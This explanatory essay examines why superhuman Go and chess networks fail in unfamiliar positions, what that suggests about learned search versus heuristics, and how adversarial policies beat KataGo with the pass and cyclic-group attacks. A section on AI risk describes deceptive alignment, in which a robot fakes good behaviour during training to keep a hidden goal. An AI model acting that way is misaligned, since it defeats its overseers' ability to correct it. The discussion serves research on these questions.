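# What the failures of superhuman Go and chess networks in unfamiliar positions show about search

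## How do Go and chess programs choose a move?

Computer programs have played chess and Go better than any human for years. IBM's Deep Blue defeated the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, and DeepMind's AlphaGo won four of five games in 2016 against Lee Sedol, one of the strongest Go players of the time. Today's leading programs combine a neural network, which judges a position in one pass of computation, with a search procedure, written by programmers, which tries out sequences of moves before the program chooses a move.

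The same programs still blunder in certain positions unlike those in their training games, sometimes against opponents an amateur would beat. These blunders are evidence about what a network learns in training. It might learn its own search procedure, which would still work on a new kind of problem, or it might learn a very large collection of rules of thumb, each tied to patterns that came up in training. To weigh the evidence, we need to know what each part of a program does.

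A program needs both search and evaluation. *Neural Networks for Chess* (Klein, 2022) illustrates the need for search with a classic attacking position. Material is level and White has slightly more space, so an evaluation without search gives White a small edge. A program has to search to find that White can give up a bishop for a pawn in front of the black king, follow with a knight check, and either checkmate or win material in every line. But no computer can search every line to the end of the game. The textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) puts the number of chess positions at about 10^47, and *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) cites a figure of about 10^172 for Go. The program therefore has to stop before the end and estimate who stands better.

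### The network and its training

The network takes a position as input and has two branches, which share most of their layers. One branch, the policy network, assigns a probability to each possible move. The other, the value network, estimates the result of the game on a scale from −1 (a certain loss) to +1 (a certain win).

DeepMind's AlphaZero set the pattern for training them. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, started from random weights and supplied no knowledge of chess beyond its rules. The program played games against itself (self-play). Before every move, for either side, it ran a tree search of 800 simulations guided by the current network. The share of visits that each move received in this search formed a probability distribution, π, and the program drew its move from π. At the end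 of the game the rules gave a result z, which was +1, 0 or −1. Gradient descent, the standard method for adjusting a network in small steps, then changed the weights θ so as to reduce the following quantity:

(z − v)² − Σ π(a) · log p(a) + c‖θ‖²

Here v is the value network's estimate, and p(a) is the policy network's probability for move a. The first term shrinks as v approaches the actual result, the second shrinks as the policy approaches the search's distribution of visits, and the third keeps the weights small. The improved network guides the next games, and the loop repeats.

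AlphaZero trained for chess by playing 44 million games against itself over nine hours, using thousands of specialised chips. It then played 100 games against Stockfish, the leading conventional program, at a minute per move, and lost none.

A search of 800 simulations looks further ahead than the network that guides it, so its visit counts usually make a better policy than the network's own output. Training pushes the network to reproduce in a single pass the visit counts that took the search 800 evaluations. The network could lower the loss by learning to look ahead internally or by learning any set of shortcuts that gave the right probabilities on the training positions.

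### How the search spends its visits

Each simulation starts at the position on the board and follows the tree of moves until it reaches a position not yet in the tree. The network evaluates that position once, and the program uses the value to update the averages along the path. Each simulation therefore adds about one position to the tree, which is why papers use "visits", "simulations", "playouts" and "nodes" almost interchangeably. When the simulations run out, the program plays the move with the most visits or, in training, samples a move according to the visit counts.

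At every step of the walk, a rule known as PUCT picks the move with the highest score. In the form that Zahavy, Veeriah and colleagues (2023), in *Diversifying AI*, give for AlphaZero, the score is

Q(s,a) + C · P(s,a) · √N(s) / (1 + N(s,a))

where s is the position and a a move in it. Q(s,a) is the average value that simulations through a have returned so far, and it starts at zero. P(s,a) is the prior, the policy network's probability for a. N(s) counts the visits to the position and N(s,a) the visits to the move. C sets the weight of exploration and grows slowly as the search gets longer. Q draws the search towards moves that have turned out well, while the second term draws it towards moves with a high prior and few visits so far. On the opponent's turn the same rule applies from the opponent's side.

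Suppose a position has three legal moves: a capture with a prior of 0.60, a retreat with 0.38 and a sacrifice with 0.02. In this example, C is 1, and the network's evaluation of the position itself counts as the first visit. The value is +0.10 after the capture and +0.05 after the retreat.

| Simulation | Score of capture | Score of retreat | Score of sacrifice | Move tried |
|---|---|---|---|---|
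| 1 | 0.600 | 0.380 | 0.020 | capture |
| 2 | 0.524 | 0.537 | 0.028 | retreat |
| 3 | 0.620 | 0.379 | 0.035 | capture |

In the second row, for instance, N(s) is 2, so the capture scores 0.10 + 0.60 × 1.414 / 2 = 0.524, and the untried retreat scores slightly higher, at 0.38 × 1.414 = 0.537.

If the average values of the other two moves stay the same, the sacrifice's score overtakes theirs only at about the 90th simulation. Suppose the sacrifice wins by force, but only several moves later, and the value network returns −0.60 because a piece is missing. The sacrifice's score then drops to −0.60 + 0.01 × √N(s), and the rule does not select it again until a little past 5,000 simulations. A search of 800 simulations therefore visits the winning move only once, because the low first value prevents the further visits that would correct it.

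Training can make the problem worse. If a move with a prior of only 2 per cent gets one visit out of 800, that share becomes the new target for its prior. AlphaZero's designers added random noise to the priors at the root of the tree during self-play so that the search would sometimes try neglected moves. *Chess AI* (Maharaj, Polson and Turk, 2021) documents a similar problem in a famous composed puzzle.

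### The programs

DeepMind never released AlphaZero. Volunteers rebuilt it as an open-source program called Leela Chess Zero, or Leela, using games contributed from many people's computers. Leela has since become much stronger than the original, but it still chooses moves by the same kind of tree search.

KataGo is the counterpart for Go. *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (Wu, 2019) reported that KataGo cut the computation needed for self-play learning by a factor of 50. After 19 days on fewer than 30 graphics processors, it surpassed the final model of ELF OpenGo, an earlier replication of AlphaZero. KataGo's network also learns side tasks, such as predicting which player will own each point of the board, and it receives some hand-made inputs. One of these marks stones that the opponent can capture in a ladder, a long forced chase across the board, so for this one pattern the programmers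 supply the outcome of the look-ahead. According to KataGo's public training site, the program has used a graph search instead of a strict tree since March 2022. This lets different move orders that lead to the same position share their results, but the difference doesn't matter for anything below.

Stockfish uses an older method, alpha-beta search. It examines moves and replies to a certain depth, then searches again more deeply, skipping any line that one player could have avoided by playing something better. It also spends less time on moves that look poor. At the end of each line, it evaluates the position with a small four-layer network built for speed. According to Maharaj and colleagues, this network learned to predict what Stockfish's earlier, hand-written evaluation would give after a moderately deep search.

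In their 2017 match, AlphaZero examined about 80,000 chess positions per second and Stockfish about 70 million. The two programs' searches also handle evaluation errors differently. AlphaZero averages the values in a branch, whereas Stockfish's alpha-beta search takes the best line for each side, so one large error can reach the root. Silver and colleagues argued that errors tend to cancel in an average. That holds if some values are too high and others too low, but averaging doesn't reduce a misjudgement that recurs in every position of a branch.

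The last group of programs doesn't use tree search. For *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) collected 10 million human games and used Stockfish 16 to evaluate every legal move in every position, which produced 15 billion evaluations. They trained transformers, the type of network behind language models, to predict those evaluations. To choose a move, the resulting program runs the network on each legal move and plays the one with the highest predicted value.

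### How much of the strength comes from search?

Players' strength is usually given on the Elo scale, where only the differences between ratings matter. If players A and B have ratings R_A and R_B, A's expected score per game, counting a draw as half a point, is 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400)). A 100-point lead gives an expected score of about 64 per cent, and a 400-point lead about 91 per cent. Ratings from different pools of players are not directly comparable. For example, the largest transformer of Ruoss and colleagues reached 2299 in a tournament among programs and 2895 in fast games against humans on the website Lichess. The scale also assumes that strength is transitive. If A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, no set of Elo ratings can describe all three results.

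Ruoss and colleagues ran a tournament in which the same engines played with and without search, a useful comparison, though now dated. They also set 10,000 chess puzzles and counted a puzzle as solved only if every move of the solution was right.

| Program | How it chose its move | Elo | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | policy network only | 1777 | 56.1% |
| AlphaZero | value network only | 1992 | 82.0% |
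| AlphaZero | tree search, 400 simulations | 2470 | 95.6% |
| Leela | policy network only | 2292 | 88.6% |
| Leela | value network only | 2418 | 95.9% |
| Leela | tree search, 400 simulations | 2858 | 99.6% |
| Transformer, 270 million parameters | predicted value of each move | 2299 | 95.4% |
| Stockfish 16 | alpha-beta search, 1.5 seconds | 2935 | 100.0% |

Leela gains 566 points from 400 simulations, enough for an expected score of about 96 per cent against its own policy network. AlphaZero gains 693, and Zahavy and colleagues put the gap between its policy network and the full program at about 1,000. Part of the advantage of "value network only" over "policy network only" comes from a small amount of search, because the program has to look at the position after each legal move to compare their values. Still, the networks alone are strong, and a program that solves nearly nine puzzles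 in ten by playing the policy network's first choice at each move has learned a great deal about tactics, in some form. Ruoss and colleagues warn against reading too much into comparisons across the families, which differ in training and in how much of the game's history they receive as input.

Both halves have improved since. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) tested a newer Leela network on a scale tied to the same 270-million-parameter transformer. Without tree search, the network reached 2374 using its policy and 2466 using its values. The second score is about level with that of AlphaZero with 400 simulations in the table. In the full engine, the network added more than 100 points over an earlier one, and Leela versions with networks of this type beat Stockfish in several major computer tournaments. Stockfish has also improved. According to its release notes, version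 17 gained up to 46 points over version 16, version 18 up to 46 more, and version 19, released in 2026, up to 44 more. These gains come from matches between neighbouring versions and cannot strictly be added together, but the program in the table is clearly well behind the current one.

For Go, Wang and colleagues estimated how KataGo's strongest network of 2022 would rate among human professionals. Without tree search, its rating was about 2738, the level of a weak professional. Eight playouts per move raised it to about 3063, within the world's top 500. Beyond 128 it was superhuman, and at 512 its rating was about 4500, more than 600 points above the best human. Each doubling of the visits added a roughly constant number of points. Researchers say a program ran at "superhuman settings" when it had enough visits per move to be stronger than any human in ordinary play. The exact figures are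 uncertain because Wang and colleagues chained them together from matches between programs, with 20 games against four professionals as the anchor. But at several hundred visits, the margin is wide enough that the network would still be superhuman despite this uncertainty.

### A few rules of Go

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on the intersections of a 19-by-19 grid. Stones don't move once placed. Stones of one colour that touch along the lines form a group, and the empty points next to a group are its liberties. A player who fills the last liberty of an opponent's group captures the whole group and removes it from the board.

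A group is alive if the opponent cannot capture it. A group usually lives by enclosing two separate empty points, called eyes. To capture it, the opponent would have to fill both eyes, but a stone placed in either one would have no liberties. A group without two eyes can still survive if it captures one of the groups around it first. Many fights become races to capture first, and the side whose group has fewer liberties generally loses. A player who miscounts the liberties can lose a very large group at once.

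A player may also pass, and two passes in a row end the game. Under the Tromp-Taylor rules common in computer Go, each side scores its own stones on the board plus the empty points that only its stones surround. Human players first agree on which stones are dead and remove them. The Tromp-Taylor rules don't include this step, so a hopeless stone inside enemy territory may still lower the enemy's score unless it is captured.

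### Unfamiliar positions

Nearly every game soon reaches a position that is new to the program. Ruoss and colleagues found that only 14.7 per cent of the positions in a fresh sample of games were in their training set of some 530 million, and most of these repeats came from the first few moves. Their network still judged new positions quite accurately. A new position is out-of-distribution only if positions of its *kind* were absent or very rare in the training data.

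Self-play can leave many kinds of position unfamiliar to the network. Even at 200 positions a game, AlphaZero's 44 million chess games contain fewer than ten billion of the 10^47 possible positions. These are not a random sample, because both sides steer towards positions that the current network rates highly. A structure that the network undervalues will therefore seldom appear, and the network has little chance to correct its evaluation. Zahavy and colleagues describe the result as one of many near-optimal ways of playing, which may generalise poorly to situations that training never produced. Familiarity is a matter of degree, and it usually has to be inferred from how a position arose, for example whether a problem composer created it or it came from a game against an opponent who plays unlike any strong player.

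KataGo's developers warn on their *Extra Networks* page that one network, tuned for matches against superhuman opponents, may play poor moves when it is behind or in some unfamiliar situations. They also offer a network for the small 9-by-9 board. They trained it for a few months on diverse positions, including large trees of positions that KataGo's main networks had badly misjudged. It is probably one of the strongest KataGo networks on that board, but they advise against using it on any other size.

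## What would count as search inside a network, and what does each account predict?

In discussions of these programs, "search" can mean three things. Tree search is the procedure described above, which the programmers wrote. Internal look-ahead is computation about future moves inside a single pass through the network. In a position with a winning knight sacrifice, for instance, the network might represent the recapture and the checkmate that follow, and assign the sacrifice a higher probability because of the checkmate. Reusable search is a search procedure that the network learned in training and that would still work on new kinds of positions or with a new goal.

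A network can look ahead without having a reusable search procedure. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) found signs of look-ahead in Leela's policy network, but only along a single line of play. It didn't test whether the network compares several lines, which is closer to what most people mean by search. A network could follow one line well in attacks common in its training games but have no procedure it can apply to an unfamiliar position.

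John Wentworth's *What's General-Purpose Search?* (2022) describes something close to reusable search. He defines general-purpose search as a process that takes a problem or goal from a fairly broad range and returns a plan that solves it. A route-finding program is a simple case, since the same code finds a way between any two towns on the map. Wentworth calls such a process retargetable. It doesn't have to solve every problem, since no practical procedure could. A chess network with reusable search would find sensible moves from a shuffled starting position, and also when the goal was changed to losing all one's pieces, provided the network was given the new goal in some form.

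You can't tell from a program's blunder which kind of search failed. In the worked example above, the tree search ran exactly as programmed, but it visited a winning sacrifice only once in 800 simulations because the value network misjudged the position after it. A network with no internal look-ahead can still be part of a superhuman program, because tree search supplies the look-ahead. A network that looks three moves ahead internally will miss a trap that takes ten moves to close. Even a reusable search would choose badly if it misjudged the positions at the end of each line.

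### The case for learned search

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) gives the standard argument that training might produce a searching network. It defines an optimizer as a system that internally searches through possible outputs or plans for those that score well on an objective represented inside the system. It calls a trained network that fits this definition a mesa-optimizer. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle but isn't an optimizer, because it doesn't run such a search. AlphaZero as a whole is an optimizer, because its programmers built in a tree search. Whether its network is also one depends on the computation inside the network, which nobody can read directly from its moves.

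Their main argument concerns variety. Suppose that a task contains N kinds of situation, each of which needs a completely different policy. Training can apply a total amount of optimization P, roughly proportional to the number of training steps. It can spend all of P on tuning rules for the N kinds, or it can spend part of it, f(x), on building a search that does an amount x of optimization each time the network runs. The optimization that reaches any one situation is then

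(P − f(x)) / N + x

The tuning is divided among all the kinds of situation, while the learned search applies in full to each one. If, for illustration, P = 10,000 and f(x) = x², the best choice is x = N/2. With 10 kinds of situation, learning to search raises the total only from 1,000 to 1,002.5. With 200 kinds, it doubles the total from 50 to 100.

Hubinger and colleagues call this a toy model and admit that N is vague. The vagueness matters a great deal for chess and Go, where almost every position is new, which suggests a huge N. But if some thousands of patterns are enough for nearly all the positions that arise in self-play, N is much smaller in practice, and tuned rules may do nearly as well.

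A second argument is that training tends to favour simple solutions, and a short search procedure can replace an enormous table of good moves. Hubinger and colleagues give chess and Go as examples, because tree search guided by heuristics works across all board positions. They thought that a plain network trained to play chess well would plausibly have to learn something like a tree search internally. The ratings above show that some networks now play strong chess without an external tree search. Either these networks have learned something like a tree search, or rules of thumb are enough for stronger chess than Hubinger and colleagues expected.

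The same paper also gives reasons why Go and chess networks might not learn to search. Programmers have already built tree search into these systems, so the networks benefit less from learning their own. The networks also compute each output in a single pass through a fixed number of layers, and such a strict limit on computing time favours ready-made heuristics. But internal look-ahead could help the policy network predict the tree search's visit counts, which it is trained to match.

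Wentworth adds that training should favour retargetable search over a search fixed to one goal, because a procedure that accepts any start and finish can call itself on subproblems. To plan a drive from Los Angeles to Seattle, for example, one can first plan the drive to Sacramento, which is a smaller problem of the same type. Wentworth also argues that an efficient search uses heuristics rather than listing complete plans and discarding the bad ones, and that it can produce new heuristics by ignoring some of the constraints. If one ignores the walls of a maze, the straight-line distance to the exit becomes a rough guide to which passage to try. On this view, the presence of heuristics in a network is no evidence against search. The test is whether the network can work out suitable heuristics for an unfamiliar problem or has only those it learned in training.

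Ivan Vendrov had earlier argued that training doesn't select for inner search, but he commented that Wentworth's post had moved him substantially towards expecting it. He noted, however, that recursion helps only networks that can loop, and the usual transformer can't loop within a forward pass. He also rejected the compactness argument. He argued that training favours small weights, which need not mean a short description, and that language models lose much of their performance when engineers shrink them by much more than half. Lucius Bushnaq, another commenter, thought that small weights and short descriptions might be nearly the same thing.

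### The case for heuristics

On the rival account, a trained network is a heuristic bundle, a large collection of pattern-based rules of thumb. The most detailed evidence comes from arithmetic. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied how four language models complete prompts such as "226 − 68 =". They replaced the activity of one component at a time with its activity on a different prompt and measured how far the answer shifted. In Llama3-8B, the model they describe most fully, about 200 neurons in each of the 16 middle and late layers were enough to produce the right answers.

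Nikankin and colleagues matched 91 per cent of the important neurons to simple rules. One neuron, for example, became active on subtractions with a result between 150 and 180 and raised the probability of every number in that range. Others responded to an even first number or to a particular remainder. No single rule gives the answer 158, but many rules together make it more probable than its neighbours. When the researchers switched off all the neurons for one rule, accuracy on the problems it applied to fell by an average of 29 percentage points from about 95 per cent.

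The sums that the model got wrong had, on average, more applicable rules than the sums it got right, but in total these rules gave slightly less support to the correct answer. If a Go or chess network works similarly, it may blunder in a position that activates many of its rules, and the position need not be unfamiliar to the network.

However, these findings about arithmetic may not carry over to chess. The language models learned arithmetic as a by-product of predicting text, whereas a chess network trains only on chess. They also read a number such as 226 as a single symbol, so they can't use the digit-by-digit method children learn. Nikankin and colleagues acknowledge that small networks trained only on modular addition (the arithmetic of a clock face) have learned a genuine algorithm.

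A closer comparison is a network trained to predict legal moves in Othello, a board game in which players trap and flip each other's discs. Researchers who analyzed the network found many separate rules, each covering a small part of the board. Some neurons, for instance, responded to particular rows of discs that make a certain move legal. The researchers couldn't rule out a compact algorithm running alongside these rules. Simple local rules can also implement a general algorithm together. A fast adding circuit in a computer chip consists of many small logical operations performed side by side, and it adds every pair of numbers that fits its inputs, even though none of the operations looks like addition. How a network performs on new inputs is therefore better evidence of whether it has learned a general algorithm than how simple its parts look.

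*Counting Arguments Provide No Evidence for AI Doom* (Belrose and Pope, 2024) extends the heuristic account to goals. Belrose and Pope argue that a network learns heuristics that different contexts activate, and that people may then describe the resulting behaviour as pursuing a goal. They doubt that training would build a general planner with a separate place for the goal. Such a planner would have to keep information that is useless for its present goal but might be useful for another, and it couldn't take every shortcut that the present goal allows. In chess, a network that only ever has to win can merge "good for winning" into every feature it computes.

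A commenter made a similar point about limited computation under an earlier post by Wentworth, *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment* (2022). A system that can perform only 10^15 operations can't compare 10^100 plans, so its success depends mostly on which few plans it considers. Wentworth replied that good search doesn't compare plans one by one. That is a fair answer to the objection as stated, but it doesn't show that training finds this kind of search.

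Nobody has settled how to recognise an unfamiliar form of search. The post *Searching for Search* points out that there are probably many more search algorithms than the textbook examples suggest. Failing to find tree search inside a network therefore doesn't rule out other kinds of search.

### Look-ahead and heuristics in competition

A network could also contain both look-ahead and learned preferences. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek, 2025) reports puzzles in which Leela's middle layers favour the winning move, but its last layers replace it with a safer one. The look-ahead seems to work in these positions, but a learned preference for safe play outweighs it. With enough tree search, the full engine finds the winning move again.

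On this mixed view, a network can look ahead and still choose a wrong move, because the move depends on how strongly each process affects the output in that position. This makes the view easy to fit to almost any result after the fact. To test it, researchers have to measure the network's internal activity as well as its moves.

### Why the dispute matters for AI risk

Hubinger and colleagues were concerned about what they call deceptive alignment. In their example, a robot moves on a small grid. Training rewards it for reaching corner A, but its own goal is corner B. It will run five times, and training can change it only after each of the first two runs. If it goes to B on the first run, training will replace its goal, and it will reach B only once. It does better by its own goal if it goes to A twice and then to B three times, so it behaves well until training ends.

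The argument for scheming requires a system that compares whole courses of action by their results. The system must also have a goal that extends beyond the current run, some model of what training rewards, and an expectation that the threat of modification will end. In his report on scheming AIs, which Belrose and Pope criticise, Joe Carlsmith notes that some discussions go further and picture a general planning engine that could be given any goal. Planning is very useful in games like Go and chess, so if even the best game networks are brittle bundles of heuristics, that would count against the premise that training readily produces such an engine.

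A chess network's failure in unfamiliar positions would be only limited evidence against search, because a planner can be narrow. Chess training involves one set of rules and one goal, so a network could learn to plan in ordinary chess positions and nowhere else. By the argument from variety, a system trained on thousands of different tasks has more to gain from general search, so a chess network's failure is weak evidence about that system.

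A planner can also rely on faulty evaluations. Belrose and Pope describe a hospital system that generates many plans for an operation and picks the one that a trained classifier rates least likely to lead to a lawsuit. With enough candidate plans, the system would find one that exploits the classifier's errors, such as cleaning the operating room forever and never operating. They use the example to argue that searching harder for a high score need not make a system pursue a goal competently. It also shows that a system can search hard and still produce absurd results, so such results don't prove that a system isn't searching.

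Written reasoning weakens the link further. A language model can write out an idea, examine it and try another, which gives it far more steps than a single pass allows. Sandmann and colleagues compare such a model to a policy network that guides a search through possible chains of reasoning. Reinforcement learning then trains the model on the chains that succeed, much as AlphaZero's network learns from its tree search. Hubinger and colleagues had already suggested that the ability to store intermediate results would favour learned search. Evidence that a game network can't search in one pass leaves open what a language model can do over thousands of written steps.

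The answer also matters for a proposed safety method. Wentworth suggests that if researchers could find a retargetable search inside an AI system, they could point it directly at a goal of their choosing. The method would not work on a bundle of heuristics, which contains no such search. Wentworth accepts this and adds that a system without one might not be very dangerous.

### Four tests

None of these writers set out predictions for all of the tests below, so the table draws inferences from their accounts.

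| Test | Reusable search | Heuristic bundle | Both in competition |
|---|---|---|---|
| An opponent seeks weaknesses | Traps work mainly when they lie deeper than the network can look | One pattern wins repeatedly, even when a short look-ahead would reveal the danger | Traps work where a strong habit outweighs the right move |
| More visits | A few more visits usually correct the error | Little improves until the tree reaches positions where the loss is obvious | The error disappears once the search outweighs the habit |
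| A changed starting position | A small loss of strength | A large loss, shrinking as the pieces reach familiar squares | Tactics suffer less than general judgement |
| A changed goal | Quick adaptation once the network receives the goal | Relearning almost from the beginning | Look-ahead carries over, but evaluations need relearning |

The opponent's test gives only limited evidence for choosing between the accounts, because every network makes some errors, and an opponent who can play thousands of games against a fixed program will probably find one. The details of KataGo's defeats by weak opponents are therefore more informative than the fact that they happened. It matters how many moves ahead the danger was visible, and whether the same trap worked in positions that looked different.

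Extra visits improve the tree search but leave the network unchanged, so if a program escapes a trap after 100,000 visits, the search its programmers wrote may be entirely responsible for the escape. The number of visits needed is better evidence about the network. If the danger is four moves away and the program still needs an enormous search to notice it, the network can't have been directing the search towards the danger.

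Changing the starting position, as Chess960 does by shuffling the pieces behind the pawns, removes familiar formations but keeps the rules and the goal. A network that uses reusable search could still lose some strength, because its search would rely on learned judgements about positions.

Changing the goal looks like the most direct test of retargetability, but an ordinary chess network has no input for a goal. If it keeps playing for checkmate after someone changes the rules, that is because it has received no information about the change. A fair test would supply the goal as an input during training or measure how quickly the network adapts with further training. Even then, slow adaptation would have more than one explanation. A commenter on Wentworth's earlier post imagined changing Stockfish's goal to holding as many pawns as possible at some point in the game. Its alpha-beta search,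 which is certainly retargetable, would still run, but the program would play badly for a while because its evaluations and stored endgame results are all built around winning.

### How much can one failure show?

A small calculation shows why the choice of test matters. All its numbers are invented for illustration. Suppose that someone considers reusable search and a heuristic bundle equally likely, and sets the mixed view aside. An opponent then finds a trap that beats the network. Say that the chance of this was 95 per cent if the network is a heuristic bundle and 80 per cent if it has reusable search. Bayes' rule multiplies the odds by the ratio of the two chances:

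1 × 0.95 / 0.80 ≈ 1.19

Odds of 1.19 to 1 put the probability of the heuristic bundle at about 54 per cent, up from 50. Although the defeat was spectacular, it hardly changed the probability because it was likely under both accounts.

Now suppose the network also loses a lot of strength from a new starting position. Assume the chance of this was 80 per cent for a heuristic bundle and 20 per cent for reusable search. The odds in favour of a heuristic bundle rise fourfold to 4.75 to 1, a probability of about 83 per cent. If the network had kept its strength, the odds would have fallen to about 0.3 to 1, or 23 per cent.

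Many weak pieces of evidence can add up, but only if they are independent. Ten independent traps, each with the ratio of 1.19, would raise the odds to about 5.6 to 1, while ten versions of one trap that all exploit the same misjudged pattern would be much closer to a single observation.

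## How does a weak opponent beat a superhuman Go program?

The best-documented defeats of a superhuman Go program come from Wang and colleagues, who trained an adversarial policy against KataGo. An adversarial policy learns only to beat one fixed opponent, called the victim. The victim was the strongest KataGo network with a reliable rating in 2022. Besides placing stones and passing, the adversary could run the victim's network on any position and use the output, but it couldn't read the weights. KataGo's code and networks are public, so anyone with enough computing power could set up the same contest.

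Wang and colleagues looked for an adversary that beat KataGo but lost to players whom KataGo beats, because wins by an adversary that was simply better at Go would reveal no particular weakness in KataGo. They also tracked how much computation the attack needed.

### Training against a frozen victim

KataGo learned from games against itself, while the adversary learned from games against the victim, a copy of KataGo whose weights stayed fixed. The adversary trained only on its own turns, because imitating the victim wouldn't help to beat it. Otherwise the training followed AlphaZero's loop of searching, playing and adjusting the network. The adversary's network had 6 blocks of layers, compared with the victim's 40, and one pass through it took about a fiftieth of the computation.

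The tree search needed one important change. On the opponent's turn, an ordinary tree search assumes that the opponent chooses moves with the same network and the same rule. The adversary's search runs the victim's policy network instead and draws the reply from its probabilities. Suppose, for illustration, that a move loses to one good reply and wins against all others, and that the victim's policy network gives the good reply a probability of 10 per cent. An ordinary search soon concentrates on the good reply, and the value of the move falls towards −1. The adversary's search averages over the replies that the victim would probably play:

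0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−1) = 0.8

It therefore recommends a move that would be terrible against a sound opponent.

This method treats the victim as if it played without tree search. Wang and colleagues also built a more accurate version that runs the victim's whole tree search at each of its simulated turns, but it takes far more computation. An adversary with 600 visits facing a victim with 4,096 would need up to about 2.5 million visits for one move. They therefore trained with the simpler version, which also worked against victims that search. But in some of the games it lost, the adversary put off a decisive capture because its model of the victim predicted no defence.

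A network with random weights loses almost every game to KataGo, so it is hard for it to learn how to win. Wang and colleagues therefore trained their adversaries against progressively stronger opponents. KataGo's developers publish networks from throughout its training, so an adversary could start against an early, weak one and move on when it won more than half its games. The stronger of the two adversaries described below first played 11 networks without tree search. It then played the last of these with search, at 2 visits per move, then 4, then 8, and eventually 131,072. During this stage, it had to win three-quarters of its games before each increase.

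Wang and colleagues measure training computation in days of work by one V100, a graphics processor common in AI research. KataGo's training took at least 15,881 days. The first adversary took 20.4 days, or 0.13 per cent of that, and the second took 2,223, or 14 per cent. The second adversary needed only about 1 million games, compared with KataGo's 57 million, but many of those games took a lot of computation because the victim searched so much. An earlier version of the second adversary, trained with 7.6 per cent of KataGo's computation, won 94 per cent of its games against a victim with 4,096 visits.

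### The pass attack

The first adversary won 1,047 of 1,048 games against KataGo without tree search. It secures one corner of the board, leaves nearly all the rest to KataGo, and scatters some weak stones through KataGo's area. KataGo could easily capture these stones, but it passes instead, as the sample games on the project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, show. The adversary then passes too, which ends the game. The Tromp-Taylor rules leave the scattered stones on the board, so the empty points around them count for neither side, while the adversary scores its whole corner.

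In a sample of 250 games, KataGo passed and lost 247 times. After its last move on the board, its value network estimated its chance of winning at above 99.5 per cent and predicted a win by 134 points on average, but it was one pass away from losing by 86. The adversary's much smaller network predicted the results of these games almost perfectly, so predicting them isn't too hard for a neural network. Wang and colleagues conjecture that KataGo misjudged the positions because they differ so much from those in its self-play games.

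An opponent sometimes needed no training to exploit the weakness. Playing without tree search, one KataGo network from about a quarter of the way through training lost every game to a program that placed stones at random and passed when a pass would win.

Wang and colleagues published this attack first, in the workshop paper *Adversarial Policies Beat Professional-Level Go AIs*. Some Go players weren't impressed, because two humans would have treated the scattered stones as dead and given KataGo the win. A commenter on the LessWrong post of the same title argued that the adversary was abusing a technicality of computer scoring and that KataGo had probably learned to play by human rules, but later added that the matter was less clear-cut than it had first seemed.

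Wang and colleagues reply that KataGo lost under rules it had trained on. Its training varied the rules from game to game and gave the network the current ones as an input, and the version used in these matches was at least as common in training as any other. KataGo also has optional settings that make it pass earlier, as a human would, but the researchers had turned them off. That answers the charge of unfairness, but the attack still isn't a good test of how well KataGo fights, since the adversary wins without capturing anything important.

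Even a little tree search defeats the attack. The workshop paper reported a win rate above 50 per cent against KataGo with nearly superhuman search. In later tests, with settings closer to those of normal matches, the adversary won only 15 per cent of games against a victim with 8 visits. It won 88 per cent when it also simulated the victim's search, but no version succeeded against 32 visits or more. Once the tree contains both passes, the rules give the exact result and the program no longer needs the value network. The network alone had missed a loss only two passes away, either because it didn't look ahead to the end of the game or because it miscounted the score there.

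Wang and colleagues then patched KataGo's code by hand so that it couldn't pass while it had any legal move outside territory that was already completely secure. The patched program was about as strong as the original, winning 461 of 1,000 games against it at 2,048 visits. The pass adversary lost all 1,000 of its games against the patched program. The patch did introduce a small weakness, because in some standoffs the side that moves first loses its stones and should pass. They then repeated the whole training procedure against the patched KataGo.

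### The cyclic attack

The second adversary wins by capturing a cyclic group, a connected group of stones that forms a closed ring around other stones. Kellin Pelrine, a member of the team and a strong amateur player, annotated a typical game. The patched KataGo played Black with 1,600 visits per move.

The adversary begins badly. According to Pelrine's commentary on *Adversarial policies in Go*, KataGo's estimated chance of winning is above 90 per cent by move 9, and a strong human in its place would also have a large advantage. On move 20, the adversary starts to build a small square group in one quarter of the board. The group is dead by normal standards. Elsewhere, the adversary plays close to the edge and lets KataGo dominate the centre.

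From move 74 the adversary uses the dead-looking group as bait. KataGo surrounds it with a connected ring of stones. Over more than 100 moves, the adversary builds a second wall outside the ring, while KataGo often plays elsewhere. Pelrine suspects that the adversary can make so many moves in this area because KataGo is already strong there and has little reason to answer them.

Until the adversary's move 189, KataGo could have saved the ring with a simple move and won by a huge margin. Pelrine thinks someone who had played Go for only a few months might have found that move, but KataGo missed it. After move 189 the ring was lost and KataGo had no chance of recovering, though the game went on for another 109 moves.

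KataGo's estimate of its chances of winning typically stays above 99 per cent for most of such a game. It then collapses, often only one move before the ring is captured. In one game the estimate swung wildly between moves 248 and 272 before it settled on a loss. The adversary's estimates change much more slowly and are less extreme.

About 220 million steps into its training, the adversary could beat KataGo's network when it played without tree search, but it wasn't yet using rings. It drew KataGo into building one enormous group with few liberties, and put many of its own stones around that group in danger of immediate capture. KataGo would then fill one of the group's last two liberties to connect some stones, and the adversary would capture the whole group. These groups were usually not rings. This method won almost no games when KataGo searched with 4,096 visits, because the capture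 came immediately after the mistake and the search could find it. At around 270 million steps the adversary switched mostly to rings, and towards the end of its training it began to set traps that took more moves to close. KataGo's network therefore misjudged several kinds of large group, and the ring was the kind that still worked when KataGo searched.

The ring has to be fairly large. When Wang and colleagues tested the adversary on smaller boards, it won only on boards of 12 by 12 or more, the sizes on which it built rings.

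### Why would a ring look safe?

David Wu, KataGo's creator, proposed an explanation in comments on *There are probably no superhuman Go AIs*, a forum post about these results. KataGo's network is convolutional. In each layer, a point on the board mainly receives information from the points next to it, so information from distant points takes many layers to arrive. Wu suggests that the network learned to count a group's liberties by passing totals along the stones. For example, if a stone has one liberty of its own and receives a count of three from the stone to its east, it passes a count of four to the west.

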